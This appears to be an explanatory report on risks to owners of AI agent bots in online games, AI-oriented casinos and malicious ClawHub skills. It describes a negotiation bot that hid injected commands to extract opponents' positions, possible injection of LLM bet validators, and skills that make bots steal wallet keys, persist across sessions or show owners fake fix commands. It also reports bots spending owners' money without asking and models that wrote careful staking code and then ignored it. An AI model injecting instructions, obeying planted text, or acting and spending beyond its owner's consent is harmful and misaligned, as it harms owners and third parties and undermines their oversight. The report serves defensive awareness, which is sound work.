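A negotiation contest provides some evidence that a bot can gain from attacking its opponent's instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 participants write instructions for negotiating bots that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every bot played every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

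One bot, Inject+Voss, hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. If an opponent then made an offer less generous than the terms it had revealed it would accept, the bot asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a technique taught by the negotiation expert Chris Voss. Inject+Voss got more value for itself than any other bot, but its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the field. The contest counted those ratings, which hurt its overall ranking. A stranger who plays a personal bot only once has little reason to care about such ratings.

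The bot with the best overall results planned its strategy in writing before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting the plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. It's unclear how much the safeguards contributed to these results and how much the planning did. It's also unclear how much of Inject+Voss's success came from the injection, because the paper doesn't compare it with an otherwise identical bot that only used Voss's question. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and newer models may resist injection better.

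*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version of Taboo that is closer to PROMPTWARS. OpenAI's o3 won fairly often as the defender, who has to guess the hidden word before saying it by accident. It struggled as the attacker because it didn't anticipate how the defender would protect itself. This is mildly reassuring, but a defender in Taboo knows what kind of trick to expect, and a bot that can spot attempts to make it say a certain word may still miss an attempt to get its owner's address.

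Attackers can also have their bots practice by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues trained two smaller models this way, then compared training methods on 1,000 game set-ups. The models that had learned to account for the opponent's future responses did substantially better than those trained in other ways. This kind of practice is easy to automate because a program can decide who won by searching the conversation for the target word. The researchers wanted to improve strategic reasoning in general, but someone could use the same method to train a more manipulative bot.

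In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and lie to the villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that when language models play, the werewolves win notably more often, whichever model or instructions the players use. It attributes this mainly to the models' difficulty in judging incomplete information. But knowing who is on which team also gives the werewolves an advantage, and win rates alone can't separate the two explanations. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses a more direct method, measuring what an observing model believes about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation.

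The players in these experiments had only a word, a role or a bargaining position to protect. The results suggest that opponents can influence what a model says during a game, but they don't measure how often an opponent could use that influence to reach an owner's files.

### Games with fixed moves

Chess gives an opponent much less room to manipulate a bot. ClawHub's *Agent Arcade Games*, a skill for a different platform with a confusingly similar name, has bots send moves in a standard notation. For example, "e2e4" moves a piece from e2 to e4. A typical position has a few dozen legal moves, none of which contains a request for a password. The server checks whether each move is valid, so an opponent who sends a sentence instead should only get an error.

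Restricting a game to legal moves also limits what a bot can reveal. In PROMPTWARS, a bot that has been fooled can put a secret in its next message, but a chess server would reject that message as an illegal move. The protection is strongest if ordinary software on the owner's side also enforces the restriction, by showing the model only the board and a list of legal moves and rejecting any output that isn't on the list.

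Some smaller risks remain. Bots on this platform choose their own names and can add a description, so a bot that looks up its opponent's profile may still read free text. The skill also has the bot read the server's responses directly, which requires trusting the operator.

Fixed moves can also work for negotiation. On the same platform, two bots divide a pool of resources over up to eight rounds by proposing a split, accepting or rejecting. Inject+Voss would have had few ways to influence the other bot there, provided the server rejected proposals containing extra text. However, the bots can't explain what they want or persuade each other, so PROMPTWARS could not be played under the same restriction.

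A list of legal moves doesn't protect a bot from instructions that arrive by another route. ClawHub's *ClawArena* describes a service that sends the bot a list of valid actions on every turn and runs each match in a session separate from the owner's main chat. But the bot also downloads rules from the server, which the operator can change. An optional feature lets the bot revise its strategy instructions after a match, so text from one game could influence later ones.

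The main way to attack a bot on ClawClash is through the challenge descriptions, which the bot fetches from a public server and has to follow to compete. In *clawclash* (2026), the security company Snyk rated this a medium risk because the descriptions enter the bot's workflow and can control what it does. ClawHub's review of PROMPTWARS doesn't include this kind of warning.

| Game | What an opponent can send | Other outside text |
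|---|---|---|
| PROMPTWARS | Messages of up to 500 characters | Possibly the opponent's Moltbook posts |
| Chess on Agent Arcade Games | A legal move | Names and descriptions of other bots |
| ClawClash | No direct messages needed | Challenge descriptions and leaderboards |
| ClawPoker | A poker action, table chat or an emoji | Information from the game server |
| Poker on DevFun Arena | A poker action with a chat message | More skill files and messages from other bots |

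Poker falls between chess and PROMPTWARS. In ClawHub's *ClawPoker*, a bot can fold, check, call or raise, and can also chat with the other players. The chat is optional, so an owner could hide it from the model without spoiling the game.

On DevFun Arena, bots submit a short chat message with each poker action to explain their decision. The operator shows hands to the public only after a delay. dev.fun's *game modes* explains that bots would otherwise read other players' chat during the hand and exploit it. The delay makes the game fairer, but a bot that reads the replay still reads strangers' text.

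DevFun Arena's *Agent Skill* warns bots to treat all outside skill files as untrusted. But it then tells them to download another skill file for the chosen game, follow its logic, and check an inbox at each heartbeat for messages from other bots. Its warning against running downloaded programs is useful, but written instructions can also make a bot do something harmful.

Fixed moves also don't stop a bot from playing longer or more often than its owner wants. ClawPoker instructs bots to play hand after hand without asking "your human", and a bot automatically folds if it takes more than 30 seconds to decide. ClawHub's *ClawdPoker* (2026), a May 2026 review of a closely related skill, found no sign of data theft but advised owners to set buy-in and session limits before starting.

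## Casinos built for AI bots

Several websites let bots gamble with real money, against the house or against each other. One, Clawd Casino, offers roulette and bets between bots, and plans to add blackjack and poker. Bots there bet on the Polygon blockchain in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one US dollar.

### From an empty wallet to a bet

A bot joins Clawd Casino through a skill, and mcp.directory's *clawdcasino* reprints version 1.4.0 of its instructions. The bot first generates a wallet and saves the wallet's private key in a file on its computer. The owner then sends USDC to the wallet's address.

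To register, the bot signs a message with the private key, which proves that it controls the wallet without revealing the key. The casino replies with an API key, which the bot saves in the same file and attaches to later requests. The bot then approves spending so that the casino can collect the bot's stakes. After checking its balance, the bot can bet 10 USDC on red with one short command.

In this quick start, the owner only has to send the money. The bot approves spending and places bets, and no step has it ask the owner first.

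### How spending approvals work

USDC runs on a contract, a program on the blockchain that records how much each wallet holds. To make an ordinary payment, the wallet's holder signs that particular transfer. The holder can instead sign a spending approval, which the USDC contract also records. This lets another party's contract withdraw up to a stated amount, all at once or in small amounts, without another signature.

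Suppose a bot approves a roulette contract to spend 50 USDC and bets 10. The contract takes the 10, leaving 40 approved. If the bot wins, the casino pays the winnings separately, and the approval stays at 40.

An approval doesn't set any money aside. The owner of a wallet with 20 USDC can approve a spender for 1 million, and the spender can then take the 20 today and whatever the owner deposits next month. The approval normally lasts until the spender has used it up or the owner cancels it.

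Clawd Casino uses a version called a permit, which follows the EIP-2612 standard. The bot signs the permission on its own computer, and the casino submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the wallet needs only USDC. But canceling an approval directly costs a small fee in Polygon's own currency, which a wallet set up this way doesn't hold. A permit's deadline limits only how long the casino can wait before submitting it, and the approval doesn't expire on that date.

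### A million USDC per game

ClawHub's *Clawd Casino* (2026), a ClawScan review from May 10, rated the casino's skill "Warn". By default, the bot approves 1 million USDC for each game. The skill's recommended command gets a list of games from the casino's server and signs an approval for every game on it. The server also supplies the spender's address, and the reviewer saw no code on the bot's side that checks it against a list of known contracts.

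Each of these problems would be less serious without the other. A large approval may never cost the owner more than the bets if the contract is well written and takes money only for bets, and a wrong address could do little damage with an approval of 5 USDC. With both problems, anyone who controls the server's replies, such as the casino's operator or someone who has broken into the server, can enter their own address and get access to everything in the wallet. The USDC contract would allow the withdrawal because the bot's signature would be valid.

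ClawScan only reads files, so its review shows what the code would allow but contains no evidence that anyone has stolen money this way. Its reviews of two other gambling skills from the same day don't report a theft either.

An owner who finds the skill elsewhere may get a different impression, since ClawKit's *clawdcasino* labels it "Official Verified" and gives it a safety score of 3 out of 5.

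ClawScan recommends using a new wallet with little money in it, approving a small amount for one game at a time, and canceling the approval afterwards. The skill has options for the game and the amount, so an owner can do much of this without changing the code. ClawScan also recommends that a person confirm every bet.

### Games that ask for the wallet's key

The stored private key is a bigger risk than any approval, because whoever has it can send all the money anywhere and sign new approvals. ClawScan flagged Clawd Casino's listing for not declaring that the skill needs this key.

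Other paid games also request the private key. ClawKit describes *clabcraw* as a skill for playing poker and chess for USDC. Its setup puts the key in an environment variable, which programs started by the bot can usually read.

ClawHub's *Snakey* listing describes a game with a $3 entry fee in which 15 to 25 bots compete as expanding snakes. ClawHub flagged an inconsistency between the listing, which marks a private key as required, and the instructions, which include a way to play that creates a new wallet automatically. An owner who reads only the listing might hand over the key to a wallet they already use, although the game needs only a wallet with enough money for the entry fee.

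### What a fair game costs

A bot can lose plenty of money in a game with no security problems. European roulette has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and 18 of them are red. A 10 USDC bet on red wins 10 with a probability of 18/37 and loses 10 with a probability of 19/37. The average result is:

10 × 18/37 − 10 × 19/37 = −10/37 ≈ −0.27 USDC

A roulette bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and loses an average of 1/37 of the stake, which is the 2.7% house edge that Clawd Casino states. A bot that bets 10 USDC on each of 1,000 spins stakes 10,000 USDC and loses about 270 on average. At one bet every five seconds, this takes less than an hour and a half.

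Luck can hide the loss for a while. After 1,000 bets on red, a little under one bot in five would still be ahead, and its owner might think the bot had found a good strategy. After 10,000 bets, only about one in 300 would be ahead, and the average loss would be about 2,700 USDC. A better model wouldn't help, because no way of choosing bets changes the average loss per stake, so the bot can only lose less by betting less.

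A misused approval can lose the owner much more than this, and much faster. Suppose a wallet holds 300 USDC. A 10 USDC spin loses 27 cents on average and 10 USDC at most. But with an approval for 1 million USDC, a dishonest spender could take all 300 at once, even if the bot never played. If the owner then deposited another 200 without canceling the approval, the spender could take that too.

Some casinos have a lower edge but make frequent betting easy. ClawHub's *Clawbet* describes bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over 60 seconds. The winners share the pool after a 1% fee. A bot that bets 1 USDC on bitcoin every minute and predicts no better than its opponents loses an average of 14.40 USDC a day over 1,440 bets.

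ClawHub's *Purpleflea Casino* lists an edge of 0.5% for most games and lets bots place 20 bets in one request. The casino also claims to protect bots' money by enforcing the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of one's money to bet:

share = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked. A winning coin flip at the casino returns 1.99 times the stake, so r is 0.99 and p is 0.5. The formula gives about −0.005, and a negative share means the bot shouldn't bet at all. A casino that applied the formula strictly would refuse every coin flip, so this one must be using some other limit.

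Purple Flea also pays bots to recruit other bots. A bot gets 10% of the net losses of the bots it recruits, and smaller percentages from the next two levels of recruits. The skill suggests adding a recommendation for the casino, with a referral code, to a bot's standing instructions. A tip from a third-party bot may therefore be an advertisement, and that bot earns more if the newcomer loses. ClawHub recorded only one installation of the skill, so this scheme probably hasn't spread far.

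### Bets that a web page decides

Bots at Clawd Casino can also bet against each other on real events. One bot writes a statement, such as "The Lakers will beat the Celtics," and includes the address of a web page that will show the result. It sets its stake and a deadline at least 24 hours away, and it always bets that the statement is true. Other bots offer stakes against it, and it chooses one. If it stakes 10 USDC and accepts an offer of 8, the winner gets 18, minus a 0.3% fee. A contract holds the money until the deadline, when a "validator" checks the page and decides who won.

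This means one of the two bettors chooses the evidence. Suppose a bot bets that a village bakery will sell more than 200 buns on Saturday, and gives the bakery's website as the source. If the bot's owner runs the website, they can change the sales figure on Saturday evening. The other bot should refuse this bet, but first it would have to find out who controls the page. Famous websites aren't always safe either, because strangers can edit or post on many of them.

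Even a reliable page can leave the result unclear. One of the skill's examples is a bet that bitcoin will be above $100,000 on February 1 according to CoinMarketCap, a website that shows current prices. The price might cross $100,000 several times that day, so the result could depend on when the validator checks.

The skill's outline of a bet doesn't specify whether the validator is a person, an ordinary program or a language model. A language model could handle many different pages, but whoever controls a page could include a prompt injection that tells the model which side to declare the winner. A bettor could then lose money even if their own bot resisted the injection, because the validator decides the outcome.

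Some developers already use language models as judges. In a hackathon project listed by Chainlink, Google's Gemini searches the web to check what happened, and a contract pays out based on its answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) says that a single model used this way can make up facts, confuse dates or agree too readily with whoever asks, with nothing in the system to correct it. The paper also reports that manipulation of oracles, the mechanisms that supply outside facts to contracts, cost cryptocurrency finance services more than $400 million in 2022. Those losses show that attackers target oracles when enough money depends on them, but not how often anyone cheats in small bets between bots.

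Strangers' text can also influence a bot before it bets. skills.sh's *claw-brawl* (2026) publishes a Snyk audit of a game in which bots must read each other's bets and reasons, and public Moltbook posts, before choosing a side. An opponent could give a false reason, which would look the same as an honest mistake. Clawbet's skill includes an instruction to check for new rules every 10 minutes, which gives the bot another source of outside text.

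### A server that knows the hidden move

ClawHub's *Agent Casino* describes a skill for playing rock-paper-scissors on the Base blockchain. Each bot stakes 1 USDC, and the casino takes no cut. The winner gains 0.80 USDC, the loser gets 0.20 back, and a tie returns both stakes.

Two bots on a blockchain can't show their moves at exactly the same time. If one publishes "rock", the other can answer with "paper". A method called commit-and-reveal solves this with a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but it's practically impossible to work backwards from the code to an unknown text. The method should work like this:

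1. Each bot chooses a move and generates a long random number, called a salt, on its own computer.
2. It computes the hash of the move and the salt together, and sends only this hash to the game's contract. This is its commitment.
3. Once the contract has both commitments, each bot reveals its move and salt.
4. The contract computes the hashes again. If they match the commitments, neither bot has changed its move, and the contract pays the winner.

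The salt is necessary because there are only three possible moves. Without it, an opponent could compute the hashes for rock, paper and scissors and see which one matched.

In the Agent Casino skill, the bot starts by sending its move to the casino's server. The server computes the commitment, generates a salt if the bot hasn't supplied one, and returns a transaction for the bot to sign. The server therefore knows the move before the opponent has chosen. ClawHub's ClawScan review, *Agent Casino* (2026), warns that this can make the game unfair. The skill tells players to keep their salt secret, so they may not realize that the casino already has it.

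Two bots that choose at random break even on average. But someone with access to the server could join as the second player and win 0.80 USDC every time, or 80 USDC over 100 games. The contracts wouldn't prevent this, even if nobody can change them, as the skill advertises, because they would receive two valid commitments and pay the winner correctly. The victim could get suspicious fairly quickly, since a bot that plays at random loses ten games in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, but a cheat could avoid this by losing some games on purpose.

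ClawScan found no evidence that anyone has cheated. It recommends creating the salt and the commitment on the player's side and sending only the commitment, which would prevent this kind of cheating.

The server also prepares the transactions that the bot signs, including deposits. If an attacker changed them, the bot could sign a payment to a stranger while trying to join a game. ClawScan recommends decoding each transaction and comparing its recipient with the contracts listed in the skill. One advantage over Clawd Casino is that the skill's code doesn't handle the wallet's private key.

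A bot also has to reveal its move within 72 hours, or its opponent can claim the game. Without this rule, a bot that saw it had lost could block the payout by refusing to reveal its move. But an honest bot can forfeit if it loses its salt or its owner switches off the computer over a long weekend.

### A prize for betting the most

ClawHub's *Casino Tournament* (2026) reviews a skill for a different service that is also called Agent Casino. In Volume King, one of the service's tournaments, the bot that wagers the most in 24 hours wins. Each bet must be at least 1 unit, with no maximum.

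A bot can wager much more than it owns because it can bet its winnings again. If the casino keeps an average of 1/37 of each stake, as in European roulette, a bot that starts with 100 USDC and plays until it has lost everything wagers 3,700 USDC on average. A rival that does the same with 200 USDC wagers an average of 7,400 USDC. The obvious way to win the prize is therefore to keep betting until the money runs out and then ask the owner for more. Whether the prize could make up for the losses depends on its size and the casino's edge, and the review gives neither.

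The bot can lose everything here without receiving a hostile message. If its owner tells it to win the tournament and doesn't set a limit, it has a reason to bet as much as possible. ClawScan rated the skill Review, which is milder than Warn, because the skill's contents match its stated purpose. ClawScan recommends that the owner confirm every bet and set firm limits on stakes and losses.

### How language models bet

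*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models would recognize a losing game and stop playing. The models started each game on a simulated slot machine with $100 and could stop at any time. Bets won 30% of the time and returned three times the stake when they won, so the models lost an average of 10% of each bet.

Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could choose a bet between $5 and $100 each time. The games used 32 versions of the prompt, some of which included the odds, an instruction for the model to maximize its reward or a request that it set itself a target.

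| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with free choice | Average loss with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $16.99 |

Some of this difference arises because small fixed bets limit how quickly a bot can lose its money. A bot that bets $10 at a time can't lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and with fixed bets, every model stopped after fewer than ten rounds on average. So the researchers ran another test in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet less. Across three models, the group that could bet less still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

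Choosing a new stake after a loss seems especially risky. Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one stake at the start and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss, so much of the difference came from how long it played.

Asking models to set their own goal also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, in a separate investment game where every option except stopping lost money on average. The increase was large in the four commercial models, small in Llama and almost zero in Gemma. The models often raised their target during play instead of stopping when they reached it, so an owner's instruction such as "choose a target and stop there" may be worse than no target at all.

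Lee and colleagues use "addiction" to describe a pattern of behavior, such as chasing losses, and don't claim that the models feel cravings. The models are small or old by current standards, and the money was imaginary. Many of the prompts left out the odds, so the models couldn't calculate that the game was unfavorable. The bankruptcy rates are still a good reason not to let a bot set its own limits, although they don't predict what a current bot would do at Clawd Casino.

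More capable models also lost money in a harder test. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models could study past results and write prediction software, but they had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on each of 120 matchdays. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%.

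Each model played the season five times. On average, every model lost money, from 7.9% of its starting funds for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 ended with nothing left. In 7 runs, the model wrote code to calculate sensible stakes but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 did this in one run, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. In another run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and switched to penny bets.

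It's hard to make money from professional bookmakers, so a loss doesn't necessarily mean a model bet foolishly. All the runs also used the same season. The unused code is more worrying, because it means a bot can describe a careful plan to its owner and then not follow it.

In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. All six lost money between January 12 and March 9, 2026, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on another exchange, Polymarket, but they started trading there four weeks later and could choose from far more markets. The difference therefore doesn't show that Polymarket is safer for bots.

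The software around the models limited the damage. It kept each model from borrowing money, moving funds to another account or putting more than 15% of its account into one market. People monitored the models, which could use only approved tools. These limits guaranteed that no model could lose more than its $10,000, though they didn't improve the models' predictions.

Frequent trading can be a problem in itself. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that a bot that ignores fees can do badly because of them. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an evaluation in which most models lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they were confident in their predictions.

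### Casinos that invite bots

Some commercial casinos began admitting bots in 2026. Realbet opened its poker tables to them in March, according to MEXC's *AI Agents Are Playing Poker for Real Money on Realbet.io* (2026). Bots can play at seven levels, from a free demo to tables where the compulsory opening bets are $25 and $50. Realbet takes 5% of every pot, so equally good bots that play each other will lose money on average.

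The casino therefore profits when bots play a lot, whoever wins. Realbet has promoted the idea with figures from Polymarket, where it says bots make up 3.7% of users but 37.4% of trading volume. If those figures are right, the average bot trades about 15 times as much as the average human.

Whale.io announced a two-week contest for bots in April, with a prize pool of 10,000 USDT, another dollar-pegged token. Claw Times reports that bots deposit real cryptocurrency and bet around the clock with "no pause button". An owner could presumably switch off the bot, but this might not cancel bets already placed. The bots play from a dedicated account, which should limit an owner's loss to the deposit unless the bot can add more money.

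It's unclear what legal protection these owners have. Claw Times points out that most gambling rules don't settle who is liable when a bot loses, or whether its bets count as gambling by its developer. Whale.io is registered in the Seychelles, and the contest announcement doesn't address either question.

*Remote gambling and software technical standards*, from Britain's Gambling Commission, covers automatic play, financial limits, collusion and third-party software, all of which matter for bots. It also covers "reality checks", which remind customers how long they have been playing, but these won't help an owner who is asleep while the bot plays. Standards like these also work only if a regulator can identify the operator, and the ClawHub listings for Clawd Casino and the rock-paper-scissors game give no homepage or known source.

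Luke James works with gambling companies for the payment company Worldpay. In *Agentic AI is changing odds in gambling*, he recommends "Know Your Agent" checks to help casinos tell harmless bots from harmful ones. These checks would mainly protect casinos from bots that exploit them, and wouldn't necessarily protect a bot's owner from the casino.

An owner who only wants to watch a bot gamble can use a casino with free virtual chips, such as one listed on ClawHub under another variation of the name Agent Casino. The bot can't lose money there, but it still sends chat messages, stores a secret key and runs a program in the background.

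## Game and trading add-ons that worked against their users

The casino skills on ClawHub at least disclose that they are for gambling. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of skills there to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, advertising them as wallet trackers, trading bots or video tools.

### What an owner gives a skill by installing it

A web browser keeps a site's code away from the files on a visitor's computer, but a skill has no such barrier by default. It becomes part of the bot's instructions and, as Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* explains, inherits the permissions the owner has already given the bot. Suppose an owner lets her bot read her documents and send email, then installs a skill for a trivia game. Nobody asks her whether the game may read her documents. If the skill's text tells the bot to look through them for her favorite subjects, the bot already has access.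 The American research organization MITRE (2026) notes that a malicious skill doesn't need to break into a system because it can "ask" the system to betray itself.

According to Koc, the bot loads a skill's full text only when the skill's description seems useful for the current task. But a single use can cause lasting changes. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes one called project-init. After a bot had used it once, every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again. Another, moltbookagent, came with a program that rewrote the bot's prompt. A bot may stay compromised even after its owner deletes a skill like this.

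### The first wave on ClawHub

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that an attacker needed only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub at the time. In January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated the risk with a skill containing a backdoor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that he inflated the skill's popularity, which led many people to download it. MITRE, apparently describing the same test, reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.

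Real attackers were using the marketplace too. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and announced on February 1 that 341 were malicious. An OpenClaw bot helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov verified every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

The professional-looking documentation for the ClawHavoc skills claimed that they needed another program to work, but that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data and files, and can steal from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows it was a program that could record what users typed.

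In the version Bitdefender describes, the bot showed its owner a fake error message and a command that would supposedly fix the problem. Owners might well trust such a request from their own bot even if they would delete it in an email from a stranger. Unlike most of the attacks in the earlier tests, which manipulated the bot, this one used the bot to manipulate its owner.

Other security companies soon published their own counts. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first week of February were malicious, but doesn't give the number it analyzed. A later Bitdefender advisory mentions almost 900 malicious skills, or nearly 20% of all packages, which implies about 4,500 packages in total. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count from the security team Antiy CERT.

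| Count by | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Announced February 1 | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender, first report | First week of February | Not stated | Not stated | About 17% |
| Antiy CERT | By February 5 | At least 1,184 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bitdefender, later report | No exact date | Almost 900 | Not stated | Nearly 20% |
| Koi, update | February 16 | 824 | More than 10,700 | Under 8% |

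Antiy counted more malicious skills on February 5 than Koi did eleven days later, perhaps because the two treated copies or deleted skills differently. The totals also depend heavily on the date, because one account was uploading a new malicious skill every few minutes. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the marketplace grew even faster, so the malicious share fell.

*Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower number, 76, because it counts only highly malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. They didn't have time to check everything their software had flagged.

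There were far fewer attackers than malicious skills. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. Bitdefender's 17% is a share of skills, so it doesn't measure the share of authors who were criminals or an owner's chance of getting malware from a popular skill.

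None of these reports gives the number of victims or the amount stolen. One publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the attackers inflated download counts, and many owners may have stopped before running the extra program.

### Polymarket skills that stole keys

Skills for the betting exchange Polymarket made up about 10% of the malicious skills in both Koi's and Bitdefender's counts, though the two companies probably counted many of the same skills. Polymarket traders are attractive targets because they often keep a wallet's private key on the same computer as the bot that trades for them.

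Most of these skills belonged to ClawHavoc and installed its malware. According to Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, a separate group took private keys directly. These skills, polymarketbtc, polymarketbtcassistant and related ones from the same publisher, sent the keys to the attacker through Telegram. As with the key that Owockibot published, a spending limit on the bot wouldn't stop the thief.

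Two other skills, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, contained working code for searching Polymarket. But Koi found that a search also opened a connection through which the attacker could run any command on the owner's computer. An owner who checked the search results might have found nothing wrong with them.

Bitdefender found a "sync" skill that its author presented as a way to back up important files. It searched the bot's workspace for private keys and copied them to the attacker's computer.

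### letssendit and the first buyer's advantage

The skill letssendit coordinates launches of new cryptocurrency tokens. It first appeared on February 2, 2026, according to LLMBase's *let's send it OpenClaw Skill* (2026). ClawHub's *let's send it* listing describes the intended process. Forty participants each commit some SOL, the main currency of the Solana blockchain. Escrow holds the SOL and returns it automatically if too few participants join. Otherwise, the token launches on Pump.fun, a website for creating and trading such tokens. Participants get their tokens gradually, which is meant to stop them from all selling at once.

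According to Unit 42, the bots that installed the skill pooled their SOL in the operator's wallet without asking their owners. Once enough bots had joined, the operator bought a token called SENDIT at its lowest price before giving any to the bots. The token then went on sale to the public.

Buying first is valuable because Pump.fun sets prices with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent each, the next 1,000 cost 2 cents each, and so on. The operator buys the first 1,000 for $10. The bots and the public then buy another 9,000 for $540, which takes the price to 10 cents. If the operator now sells his 1,000 tokens, he gets $100, a $90 profit.

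The other buyers paid $540 but would get back only $450 if they all sold. Ignoring fees, the operator gains the $90 they lose. The last to sell lose the most, and the bots may be among them if they have to wait for their tokens.

Unit 42 says the scheme worked by pooling money and having the operator buy early, but it presents the harm to later buyers only as a possibility. They could mistake the bots' activity for real public interest, and the operator could then sell at their expense. Unit 42 calls this "pump-and-dump", in which someone drives up a price to sell to latecomers. It doesn't say how many bots or how much money was involved, and it identifies no victims. It mentions several confirmed launches but doesn't identify the transactions, which would be public on the blockchain.

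The scheme may not have been large. In April 2026, ClawHub showed about 1,500 downloads of letssendit but only one installation ever, although a launch needs 40 participants. Bots could have joined without installing the skill through ClawHub, so the installation count may understate participation. FXEmpire's *let's send it (SENDIT) Profile & Statistics* listed a SENDIT token at about $0.000003 in early May, but the price doesn't show who made or lost money.

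The accounts also differ on who held the pooled money. ClawHub's reviewer found that the skill had bots send SOL to a "vault" address. A contract on the blockchain could control that address and enforce refunds, but Unit 42's account implies that the operator has the key, in which case a refund depends on his honesty. An owner can't tell which is true from the skill's description and would have to check the address on the blockchain before the bot pays.

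The people most at risk in Unit 42's account are outside buyers who never installed anything. A bot's owner could make money from the launch, but might also have helped with a fraud. Unit 42 advises companies to block the skill partly for this reason.

### money-radar and advice that could change every day

money-radar offered advice on foreign financial products to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and services for sending money abroad. According to Unit 42, the skill had the bot download a list of products from the publisher's server every time someone used it, before answering any question. The list contained about 60 products in eight categories. Each came with a referral link, which identifies the publisher so that he can collect a commission, and the skill told the bot always to use these links.

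Referral links are common on websites that compare financial products, and they don't make a recommendation wrong. The skill's file also disclosed the tracking, so an owner who read Chinese and looked there could have found it. But an owner who only asks the bot which bank to use may take the answer for neutral advice. Unit 42 doesn't report how many people followed a recommendation or whether any of them paid more as a result.

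The publisher could change the list whenever he liked. Suppose that on the day of the review, the list recommends the cheapest service for sending money to Singapore, which charges 1%. A month later, the publisher replaces that service with one that charges 4% and pays him a larger commission. Someone who sends $2,000 now pays a fee of $80 instead of $20. Scanning the files on the owner's computer again would find nothing new, because only the server's answer has changed.

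A review at installation can show that a skill depends on someone else's server, but not what that server will send next month. Running the skill in a sandbox would help somewhat, because the reviewer would see the server's current response. But the server could change its response later or send different responses to different visitors. The reviewer can still reject the skill on the grounds that a financial adviser shouldn't depend on a list its publisher can change at any time.

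Unit 42 reports only product lists and referral links, but a skill that lets a server supply instructions would be riskier. Moltbook's heartbeat file worked this way, as do several of the games that download their rules.

A publisher can also change the skill itself. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on an attack on skills.sh, a different marketplace. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names, then added instructions to steal credentials after people had been downloading the copies for a while. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, though this isn't the number of people affected, since the same person can install a skill many times.

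### What is known about santi-text-game

santi-text-game is the only skill in Unit 42's report whose name suggests a game. It appears in a list of indicators of compromise, which are names, addresses and file fingerprints that can help someone find out whether an attacker has reached their computer.

The skill isn't one of the five that Unit 42 examines in detail in its report, and the list doesn't connect it to a particular server or file. There is no information about what it did, whether it contained a playable game, or whether it harmed anyone. An owner who finds it on a computer has good reason to remove it and look for other signs of an attack, but its name alone doesn't show that attackers have used games to rob bot owners. The documented cases mostly involve trading tools.

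### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub was slow to react at first. Paul McCarty, a researcher who had found 386 malicious skills there, contacted OpenClaw's team several times in early February. McCarty told Infosecurity Magazine that Steinberger had said he had too much else to do. ClawHub then gave users a way to report suspicious skills, according to The Hacker News (2026).

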